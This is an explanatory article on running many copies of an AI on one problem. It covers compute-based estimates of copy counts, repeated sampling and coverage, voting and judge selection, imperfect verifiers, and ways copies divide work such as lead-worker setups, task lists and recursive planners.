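# Running many copies of a human-level AI on one problem, compared with running one more capable mind

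## What does it mean to run many copies of one AI?

Running many copies of an AI means starting several processes from a single trained model and having them work at the same time. The copies share the same learned abilities, but each has its own instructions and its own work. Companies already do this constantly. When ten thousand people use a chatbot in the same second, roughly ten thousand copies are running, each working separately from the others. People disagree about what would happen if thousands or millions of copies worked together on one problem. Some expect such a group to match a single, far more capable mind, while others expect it to be more like a very large office staffed by identical employees.

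### Weights, context and chance

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

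The copies differ in their context, which is the text each copy has in view: its instructions, any documents, and its own work so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Suppose that, at the start of an algebra problem, the word "factor" has a 60% chance of coming next and "expand" has 30%. Of ten copies with exactly the same problem, about six will begin with "factor" and three with "expand". Each then continues from its own earlier words, so the attempts can become very different. Developers can also switch the randomness off and always take the most likely token, in which case copies with the same context produce nearly the same text.

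The word "copy" is slightly misleading, because copies running on the same hardware can share one set of weights. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examines Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, running on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and one set serves every copy on the rack. At each step the chips load the weights once and use them to produce the next token for hundreds of copies together. Each copy needs its own share of the arithmetic and its own cache of intermediate results, which takes up about 280 megabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens.

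An AI developer pays to train a model once, and after that pays only for each copy's inference compute, the computation used to run the trained model. Human expertise is different because each new surgeon has to spend years in medical school.

### What counts as "human-level"

Discussions of mass copying usually start from an AI about as capable as a person. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many such systems could exist at first, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can autonomously do virtually anything a human professional can do. This standard is demanding because a system that is bad at even one important thing fails it.

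Real AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. In October 2026 Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, according to a new test, the best models could not yet automate AI research and development. A month later, in the same newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described an openly available model that had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input, for about $1,000 each. Few professional programmers could do that. By the time an AI's weakest skill reaches a professional's level, many of its other skills will be far above that level, so there will probably never be a system that is human-level at everything and superhuman at nothing.

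A looser definition is more useful, in which a human-level AI does most intellectual work about as well as a capable human professional. This definition still leaves out how much the workers differ from one another, which matters for copying. A thousand copies of an AI all start with the same strengths and gaps, while those of a thousand people hired by a company vary from person to person.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

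Much of this dispute uses terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways a system could exceed human minds.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom illustrates this by arguing that speed and numbers are not the main differences between people and chimpanzees, and that neither more time nor more chimpanzees would produce a theory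 of gravity.

Bostrom counts firms and scientific communities among the existing cognitive systems that a collective superintelligence must outperform, so a hundred thousand competent copies would not qualify merely by matching a large company. He thought collectives do best on problems that break easily into parts that members can solve in parallel and check separately.

Running more copies most directly produces the collective form. Letting one copy think for longer is closer to the speed form, since the same mind gets more steps before its deadline. Neither obviously gives the quality form, and Bostrom held that a quality superintelligence could solve problems beyond the direct reach of the other two. He also argued that any of the three could in time develop the technology to build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. Much of the disagreement about copies is over how far the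 collective form can substitute for the quality form.

### How many copies could run

A rough answer comes from comparing the cost of training with the cost of running. To process one token, a model uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 operations per weight. (Many current models activate only some of their weights for each token, and only those count.) Training costs about three times as much per token, because after each prediction the computer has to work backwards through the model to find how every weight should change, and this takes roughly 4 more operations per weight. With *N* for the number of active weights, or parameters, and *D* for the number of training tokens:

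- training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*
- compute to generate one token ≈ 2 × *N*
- tokens that the training compute could generate ≈ 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same computers could then generate 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 5.8 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the developer can run roughly 116,000 copies at once.

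The number of copies that the training cluster can run doesn't depend on the size of the model. Training a model twice as large on the same data in the same time takes twice the computing power, but so does running each copy. The number depends only on the amount of training data, the length of the training run and the speed of each copy. Differences in speed alone explain much of the spread between published figures. *Counting AGIs* describes a calculation by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, which arrived at 300,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4. Davidson's inputs amount to about 10 trillion training tokens, a 115-day run and 10 tokens a second per copy. At 50 tokens a second, the same hardware would run 60,000 copies.

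Estimating how many human workers the copies equal is even less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate from 2025, converts tokens into human work in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second counts the tokens GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks of known length, which comes to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day of human work. The 116,000 copies would write about 500 billion tokens a day, which equals the daily work of two million people at the first rate and of between 60,000 and 600,000 at the second. Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI is about 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covers only the tasks that the AI could do at all.

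The simple sum also leaves out the computation needed for reading. An agent, meaning a copy that acts over many steps with tools such as a search engine, mostly reads. Epoch AI's analysis of the compute crunch represents agents' requests as 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. At 25 tokens read for each one written, the computation per written token rises 26-fold, which reduces the number of copies from 116,000 to about 4,500. Operators can avoid much of this extra computation by storing the cache for text that a copy has already read, but this takes memory.

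Memory also limits how much the copies can produce. When a model generates text, the chips usually spend longer moving data than calculating. Many copies can share one set of weights, which spreads that burden, but each copy needs its own cache, which grows with every token of context. In the Kimi example, each extra copy raises a rack's total output up to about 870 copies when contexts are 8,000 tokens long, but only up to about 130 when they are 25,000. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's latest-generation chips worldwide, as of late 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second with the short contexts and 500 million with contexts of 128,000 tokens. Longer contexts alone account for this fortyfold drop, and hard problems tend to need long contexts.

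Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the count. A formula based on 15 trillion tokens of text leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a developer fits an equal amount of that compute into the same 90 days, the cluster must be twice as large, and it can then run twice as many copies. Developers also own computers that they don't use for the training run. *Counting AGIs* points out that if training occupies a tenth of a company's machines, the company could in principle run ten times as many copies as the training cluster alone could.

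### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky gave a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain, among other things, as a guide to how much computation advanced AI would need. Karnofsky assumed that the system would be trained around 2036 using 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The 116,000 copies above, working for 90 days, come to about 28,500 copy-years, so the two estimates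 differ by a factor of eleven thousand.

Hardly any of that gap comes from the compute needed to run a copy. At 50 tokens a second, a model with a trillion active weights would use 10^14 operations a second. That is a large model, but not an outlandish one. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, however, takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, and Karnofsky's figure is eleven thousand times that. Training runs may well reach his figure. *Counting AGIs* uses Epoch AI's work to project that the largest possible run will pass 10^30 operations in 2034.

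It is doubtful that the compute needed to run each copy would stay fixed while training compute grows. Developers have often followed a rule, which Davidson's calculation also uses, that a model's size and its training data should grow in proportion. Under that rule, eleven thousand times more training compute means about a hundred times more data and a model a hundred times larger. The number of copies then rises about a hundredfold, to some 12 million at once, and each copy takes a hundred times more compute to run. Running hundreds of millions would require human-level AI to need an extremely large amount of compute to train but still fairly little to run. Efficiency gains could make that possible, but the arithmetic does not show that they will. Later forecasts have mostly used fewer, faster copies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes of millions of instances in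 *The Adolescence of Technology*, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has one company running about a million at 50 times human thinking speed.

Estimates based on chip supply avoid some of these problems. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips would be supplied from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. According to Stewart's summary of the research, the chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models, or nearly two billion on a cheaper one. These totals cover new chips worldwide, so no single developer could put all these agents on one problem.

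The capacity to run agents is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Newer chips have improved at serving models by more than their arithmetic speed would suggest. A calculation based only on arithmetic speed, like the one that gave 116,000, will therefore tend to understate how fast the number of copies can rise.

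### Three separate questions

None of these figures measures what the copies could accomplish on one problem, and arguments about that often mix several questions. The first is whether a thousand attempts reach answers that a single attempt, or a single better model, would not. If they do, the next question is how the copies can share the work. Some problems split into parts that any copy can do in any order, while others are a long chain in which each step needs the one before. Another question is how much the copies' viewpoints differ. People value a second opinion because it comes from someone with a different education and different habits of thought. Copies of one model have had the same training, so any differences in how they approach a problem must come from their contexts or from the random sampling of tokens.

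## How much do repeated independent attempts help?

The simplest way to use many copies on one problem is to give them all the same task and let them work without communicating. Nobody has to divide the problem or merge partial results, and with enough hardware a thousand attempts take little longer than one. How much this helps depends on how often a single attempt succeeds and whether anyone can tell which attempts succeeded.

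### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt solves the problem, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives:

- chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

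If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but some batches of a hundred produce several and others produce none. Three hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 95%.

The chance of at least one success is again about 63% whenever *p* is small and the number of attempts is 1/*p*. For example, if each of the 116,000 copies that the training cluster could run at once had a 1 in 116,000 chance of solving a problem, the group would solve it about 63% of the time. Yet anyone who had watched a few dozen attempts would have concluded that the model couldn't solve it.

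The formula assumes that attempts are independent. This is very nearly true for copies of one model with the same prompt, because the software draws each copy's tokens separately. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined logs of five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times. The success rate on each problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. Copies tend to fail on the same problems, but the formula already allows for that because *p* is low on those problems.

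### What happens on a whole benchmark

Researchers usually report a model's average success rate over a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, but the formula doesn't work on averages. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the model solves the first in 20% of attempts and can't solve the second at all. Its average success rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts 88% after 20 attempts. In fact, the model will almost certainly have solved the first problem by then but not the second, so the average is 49%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

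A gentler spread of difficulty also slows progress. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Ninety-nine attempts therefore leave 1% unsolved. If every problem had *p* = 50%, the same average, almost none would be left after 20 attempts. Progress is slower with the spread because the easy problems are solved in the first few attempts, and nearly all later attempts go to the hard ones.

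*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Models made up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem in school maths, competition maths, formal proofs and competitive programming. A coding agent also made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source software projects. The main measure was coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. On competition maths, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

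Some of those successes could be lucky guesses, since a maths answer is often just a short number. Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 solutions to school problems that reached the correct answer, and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. But the larger Llama model wrote those solutions, so the check doesn't show how much of Pythia's 57% came from valid reasoning.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same data to explain the shape of the curves. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average failure rate across problems followed a power law, in which the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to *k*^−*b* for some constant *b*. They proved that this happens when enough problems have a *p* close to zero, and that the number of such problems determines *b*.

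Progress is very slow when *b* is small. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) fitted a value of 0.12 to the SWE-bench Lite attempts. With that value, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/0.12), or about 320, times as many attempts. For a small Llama model on short programming exercises, the value was 0.34, so halving the unsolved share would take about eight times as many attempts.

Even with 10,000 attempts, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem. Brown and colleagues point out that, in principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write any program, but this could take longer than any computer will run. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call such cases blind spots. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 software tasks of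 SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0%. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised this only to 79.2%. This plateau doesn't prove that *p* is exactly zero on the remaining fifth, but it does mean that a few more attempts would solve almost none of those tasks.

Larger recent models also gain from repetition, though the gains vary widely. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, gave nine models 149 tasks in which a scientist needs to adapt a laboratory procedure. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit on an average attempt and about 75% when the best of ten counted, which closed 39.5% of the gap to a perfect score. The three GPT-5.6 models closed only about a fifth of theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were level on single attempts, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead with ten because its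 answers varied more. Extra copies of a more consistent model add less. Part of each gain may be luck in the grading, because another AI scored the answers and taking the highest of ten scores favours answers that it overrated.

### Why the answer needs checking

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt produces a right answer. Finding that answer requires a verifier, which is anything that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Lean, a computer language for formal proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so one valid proof among ten thousand attempts is enough. Software has test suites, which are less strict. Most questions people ask experts, such as which of two drugs will suit a patient better, have no quick check of either kind.

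Without a verifier, someone has to choose an answer another way, usually by a vote among the attempts, a judge model that reads and compares them, or a reward model trained to give each answer a numerical score. Brown and colleagues tried voting, reward-model scoring and a mix of the two on competition maths, with attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share answered correctly by the best of the three selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

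### Choosing by vote

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

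If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct ones settles near 60%, which is a majority. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the share settles near 40% and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so the group would do better to let one member decide.

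Copies of one model fit Condorcet's assumptions unusually well on any single question, because they vote independently and have the same probability *p* of being right. But *p* changes from question to question, so a vote makes the group nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theorem for people whose shared evidence is sometimes misleading. If they are competent more often than not, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at roughly the share of cases in which the evidence supports the right answer. For copies, the limit is the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer.

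Extra votes can lower average accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time on half of a test's yes-or-no questions and 45% of the time on the other half, a single copy scores 62.5% on average. A majority vote of eleven copies scores about 68%, because accuracy rises quickly on the easier half and falls slowly on the harder half. With 101 votes the score drops to about 58%, and it approaches 50% as more are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works out which curves of accuracy against number of votes are possible in general, including some that change direction infinitely many times.

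When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote among attempts without a majority, as long as it is the most common. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of different answers, the vote will select the right one. But if 40% of attempts agree on one particular mistake, the vote converges on that mistake as attempts are added. The chance of a right answer then falls from 30% with a single attempt to roughly 11% with a vote among 101, even though at least one of those attempts is practically certain to be right.

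Bay and Yearick measured both effects in the logs of the small Llama model. Coverage reached 88% with 256 attempts, while the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so for most of the problems the vote got right, the right answer was in a minority and the errors were scattered. The vote settled so early because the 256 attempts at a typical problem were only as varied as about 13 equally common answers.

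Results from other tests look similar. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields. Voting raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 68.7%, with no further improvement after around ten attempts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used 198 graduate-level science questions and found that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of them for one family of small models and on 66% for another. Strong agreement among the attempts was no guide to correctness, so it couldn't be used to identify those questions. A rule that used agreement to decide how many votes to collect changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

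All these voting results come from small or older models. A better model's most common answer will be right more often, so voting will stop helping at a higher level of accuracy. There will still be a limit, because voting cancels random error exponentially fast but doesn't reduce systematic error, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows mathematically.

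### Judges and scores

A judge model can do better than a vote because it reads the answers, so it can pick a right answer that appears only once. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 nano, Sunkaraneni and colleagues first used critics to remove patches that looked wrong. A judge model then compared the remaining patches in pairs, several times over, and the system kept the patch that won the most pairings. The system solved 76.4% of the tasks. A perfect judge would have raised the score from 67.0% to 79.0%, so the system recovered 78% of the possible gain. The selection never used the hidden tests that decided the final score. Of the tasks the system still failed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so a perfect judge would have failed them too.

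Condorcet's theorem explains how a mediocre judge can manage this. If it picks the right patch from a pair 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 comparisons picks it 98% of the time. This works only if the judge picks the right patch more than half the time on that particular pair. If it favors the wrong patch, more comparisons make the majority more likely to choose that patch.

A judge can choose better when it sees more of the code. Sunkaraneni and colleagues took a fixed set of patches by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and gave the judge access to the rest of the code. Its accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong patch rose from 54% to 59%, and it recovered 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%. Training can also help. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a trained verifier for Countdown, a puzzle about reaching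 a target number by arithmetic. When choosing among 32 attempts that included both right and wrong ones, the verifier picked a wrong one 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models are also better at choosing among attempts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had models search for formulas that fit scientific data, then compared the formula each model submitted with the best one it had tried. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost about a quarter as much from choosing poorly as the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did. Each copy chose only among its own candidates, and a formula's fit to the available data gave a strong hint about which was best, so the result may not carry over to choosing among a thousand essays.

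Choosing the answer with the highest numerical score can become less reliable as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a reward model gives right answers an average score of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 2. With one of each, the right answer scores higher about two times in three. With 500 of each, the top-scoring answer will almost always be wrong, because the highest score is about 4 among the right answers and about 6 among the wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right and wrong answers, and confirms in experiments that additional attempts can lower accuracy.

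### Verifiers that make mistakes

Test suites usually catch wrong programs, but the ones they miss matter much more when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose that a suite accepts every right solution and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the solutions that pass are right. If it is right 1% of the time, only about half of them are, and at 0.1% only one in eleven is. Making more attempts doesn't change these odds, because false passes increase in proportion to correct ones. A solution that passes only after hundreds of failures therefore deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts rechecked maths solutions that had passed an imperfect verifier. The more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of its passes that were false.

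Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied repeated attempts at short programming exercises. They let models retry until a solution passed the exercise's original tests, then applied a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more false passes, meaning solutions that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones, so a weak model with unlimited retries could still be less accurate than a strong model with one attempt. They also found that if a wrong program does harm, the best number of retries is often below ten, even with free computation, and sometimes zero when a bug does more harm than a working program does good. Today's models rarely fail exercises this easy, but a developer who uses thousands of copies will be using them on problems where success is rare, and false passes will limit the value of retries there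 too.

Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions known to be correct. This kind of error is less harmful because another attempt may pass, but if the answer key is wrong, no correct answer will pass. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 school maths problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to the remaining problem was incorrect.

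A task that lacks a good verifier can sometimes be restated so that it has one. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean, whose proof checker can then test any number of attempts. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but only once, however many copies work on the proof.

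## How can copies divide one problem?

When copies make independent attempts, each one does the whole job. That works for a competition problem, but it would be impractical to have a thousand copies each write an entire web browser and then keep the best one. For a job that size, the copies have to take different parts, and deciding who takes which part is harder for them than for people. In a meeting, people can divide the work using differences between them, such as who knows the database or who speaks first, but copies of one model start with no such differences.

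### Breaking the symmetry

If two copies receive the same list of ten subtasks and the same instruction to pick one, with the randomness switched off, they compute the same probabilities and pick the same subtask. Letting them talk doesn't help, because each announces that it will take the first subtask, reads the same announcement from the other and gives way, so both move to the second.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a general result of this kind in 1980. If identical processors in a ring all run the same deterministic program in step, with nothing to tell them apart, they cannot elect a single leader. They start in the same state and each receives the same messages from its neighbours, so they are all in the same state after every step. If one declares itself the leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

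Any difference between the copies gets around this. The software that starts them can give each one a number, and copy 17 then takes subtask 17. Being identical can even be useful here. If the copies write out the list of subtasks before they learn their numbers, they should all write the same list, and each can start on its own item without exchanging a single message. (In practice it is safer for one copy to write the list and send it round, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change the text.)

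Randomness also breaks the symmetry, but it wastes work. If 100 copies each choose at random among 100 subtasks, each subtask has about a 63% chance of being chosen at least once, so the copies cover only about 63 of them. Many of those 63 have two or three copies on them. Covering all 100 this way would take about 520 copies on average. These figures hold only if the copies have no favourites. If each copy has a 50% chance of choosing the same attractive subtask, and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest, 100 copies cover only about 40.

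It is much more efficient to use the random draw to choose a leader, which can then hand out the subtasks. If each of the 100 copies gets a random number between one and a million and the copy with the highest number leads, the chance of a tie for first place is about 1 in 20,000. In most real systems, the software skips the draw and makes one copy the coordinator by giving it a different prompt.

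Copies can also become different through the work itself. In *SwarmWorld*, a paper by Pal, Wang and Buehler discussed by Downes (2026), agents built up technologies in a shared simulated world. Nobody assigned them roles, but some became explorers and others became builders, maintainers or go-betweens. A plausible reason is that each copy's context records what it has done so far, so a copy that happened to start by building is more likely to keep building. Interaction helped most when success depended on developing and maintaining many technologies together, and less when the aim was to find one record-setting object, a kind of search that independent attempts already handle well.

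### Serial depth

Even a perfect division of labour can't change the order in which some steps have to happen. Take a small program with three components that all rely on one file format:

```
                  ┌─> B: reader  (3 h) ─┐
A: format (1 h) ──┼─> C: search  (4 h) ─┼──> E: join (2 h) ──> F: test (1 h)
                  └─> D: display (2 h) ─┘
```

One copy needs 13 hours for this. Two copies need 9, because one can write the search while the other writes the reader and then the display. Three copies need 8, and so do a thousand, because the format, the search, the joining and the testing must be done in order. The length of this longest chain is the task's serial depth. To finish sooner, the team needs faster copies or a better plan. If the search can be split into two halves of two hours each, the longest chain runs through the reader instead and takes 7 hours.

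Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Let *p* be the share of the work (not, here, a chance of success) that *N* copies can divide evenly among themselves, while the rest has to run one step at a time. Amdahl's law gives:

- speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

| Share that can run in parallel | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
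|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

If 95% of a job can run in parallel, a thousand copies finish it 19.6 times faster than one copy, and even a million copies finish it less than 20 times faster. Moving another 4% of the job into the parallel part would then speed it up more than adding any number of copies.

The law overstates the speedup because it ignores the work of dividing the problem and combining the results. But it also assumes the problem stays the same size, and John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually take on a bigger problem. A thousand copies may not finish a literature review much sooner than fifty would, but they could read twenty times as many papers in the same time. It is harder to say how far this helps in science. The economist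 Philip Trammell has modelled the limits on doing research in parallel.

Real projects have far bigger graphs than the example, and nobody can draw them in advance because finishing one step reveals the next. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates such graphs for tasks that resemble a search for a better recipe for training an AI model. Each step tries a variant of an earlier recipe, and some steps merge several. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. A step takes 1 unit of time in the top layer and 10 in the deepest. Early variants usually beat the recipe they build on, but in the deepest layer only about one in three does. Chai fitted several features of the graphs to two real automated searches, one for language models and one for an image generator.

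In what Chai calls a standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps. Chai scores each run by the share of steps it completes and the best recipe it finds. Chai argues that, under suitable conditions, such simulations can roughly estimate the best team structure and how a team's results will grow with its size.

With these settings, even unlimited agents could finish a typical graph only about thirty times faster than one agent, because all its steps add up to about 3,000 units of time and a chain from the top layer to the bottom takes about 94. Extra agents can explore more branches at each layer, but they can't skip layers. Looking for just the best recipe would still mean following most of the long chain, since the best recipe was 94% and 92% of the way down in the two real searches. Both real graphs came from searches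 for training recipes, though, and the graph for a legal case or a building design might have a very different shape.

### A lead with workers

The most common arrangement puts one copy in charge. In the definition given by *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models run such teams, the lead reads the task, plans it and creates workers as needed. It gives each worker a role, a set of tools and a context containing its subtask, and it can choose which model the worker runs on. The workers carry out their subtasks at the same time and report back, and the lead combines the reports into an answer.

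Dividing a problem saves time and also lets each copy work with only the text for its own part. If one copy does five unrelated subtasks in a row, it carries the text of the first four while working on the fifth, which uses memory and can confuse it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent and its workers did 90.2% better than a single copy of Claude Opus 4 on the company's internal test. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so part of the gain may come from doing more work.

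The lead and its workers usually communicate only through the instructions it sends and the reports they return, and both can fail. If the lead describes two subtasks vaguely, two workers may do the same research without knowing it. Reports lose information because a worker may read 100,000 tokens and send back 1,000. If the report omits that a crucial figure was only a forecast, the lead has no way of noticing. Longer reports would soon overload the lead, since a thousand workers sending 1,000 tokens each already give it a million tokens to read.

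### Task lists and message boards

Copies can also organise themselves around a shared list of tasks. Each copy claims a task, does it, records the result and adds any new tasks it has discovered. If two copies claim the same task, the database holding the list accepts the first claim and rejects the other, so identical copies end up on different tasks. The list also remains after a copy stops and its context disappears. *Coding agent swarms* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, includes lasting records of work, separate roles and a mechanism for merging conflicting changes among the patterns emerging in large teams of coding agents, but it advises caution about the whole approach.

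Requiring copies to claim shared files before working on them can bring a team almost to a halt. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of one such effort, twenty agents that had to lock shared files got only as much done as two or three. Some forgot to release their locks, and others crashed while holding them. A looser system let every agent read freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This system broke less often, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. Task lists also tend to leave out the reasons behind the tasks, so a new copy may undo a design decision that an earlier one made for good reason.

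Copies can share more of that reasoning on a message board. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a mode of its Antigravity coding tool, named agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared board, while a verifier checks their work. The names let agents refer to one another. The main weakness of a board is the amount of reading. If ten copies post ten messages each and each copy reads all the others' messages, the team does 900 readings. With a hundred copies it does 99,000, or 110 times as many. A large team therefore has to split into groups or limit who reads what. Two copies can also announce at the same moment that they will take the same part.

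### Recursive splitting

A planner can divide a goal among other planners, who divide their parts again until each piece is small enough for one worker. If every planner creates ten pieces, three levels of splitting reach a thousand workers, and each planner has at most ten reports to read, instead of the thousand a single lead would have.

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, divided a team of agents into planners and workers. Each agent either plans or writes code, never both, so its context stays focused on one kind of work. Lin suspects that this focus, more than working in parallel, is why the team can grow. A single agent on a long project tends to lose track of either the goal or the details of its current task.

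Cursor compared an old and a new version of its system by having each rebuild the database program SQLite in another programming language from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, the old version saved about 68,000 changes in two hours, roughly 70 times the new version's pace. Most of this work was probably wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor paused the run, including 7,771 in one file that 1,173 agents had touched. Planners that didn't know about each other built the same things twice, and the program ended up with three SQL packages. The new version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, and by then its database answered 80% of the test queries correctly.

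Lin attributes the improvement to several fixes. Planners now make design decisions themselves and must never give the same question to two branches. They record each decision in a shared document, and any code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it that the compiler checks. When two edits conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Workers can report a file that has grown too large, and another agent then splits it. Agents were reluctant to change central parts of the program, so they may now make a breaking change if they leave a note explaining why. Every agent whose work stops compiling as a result finds the note and adapts.

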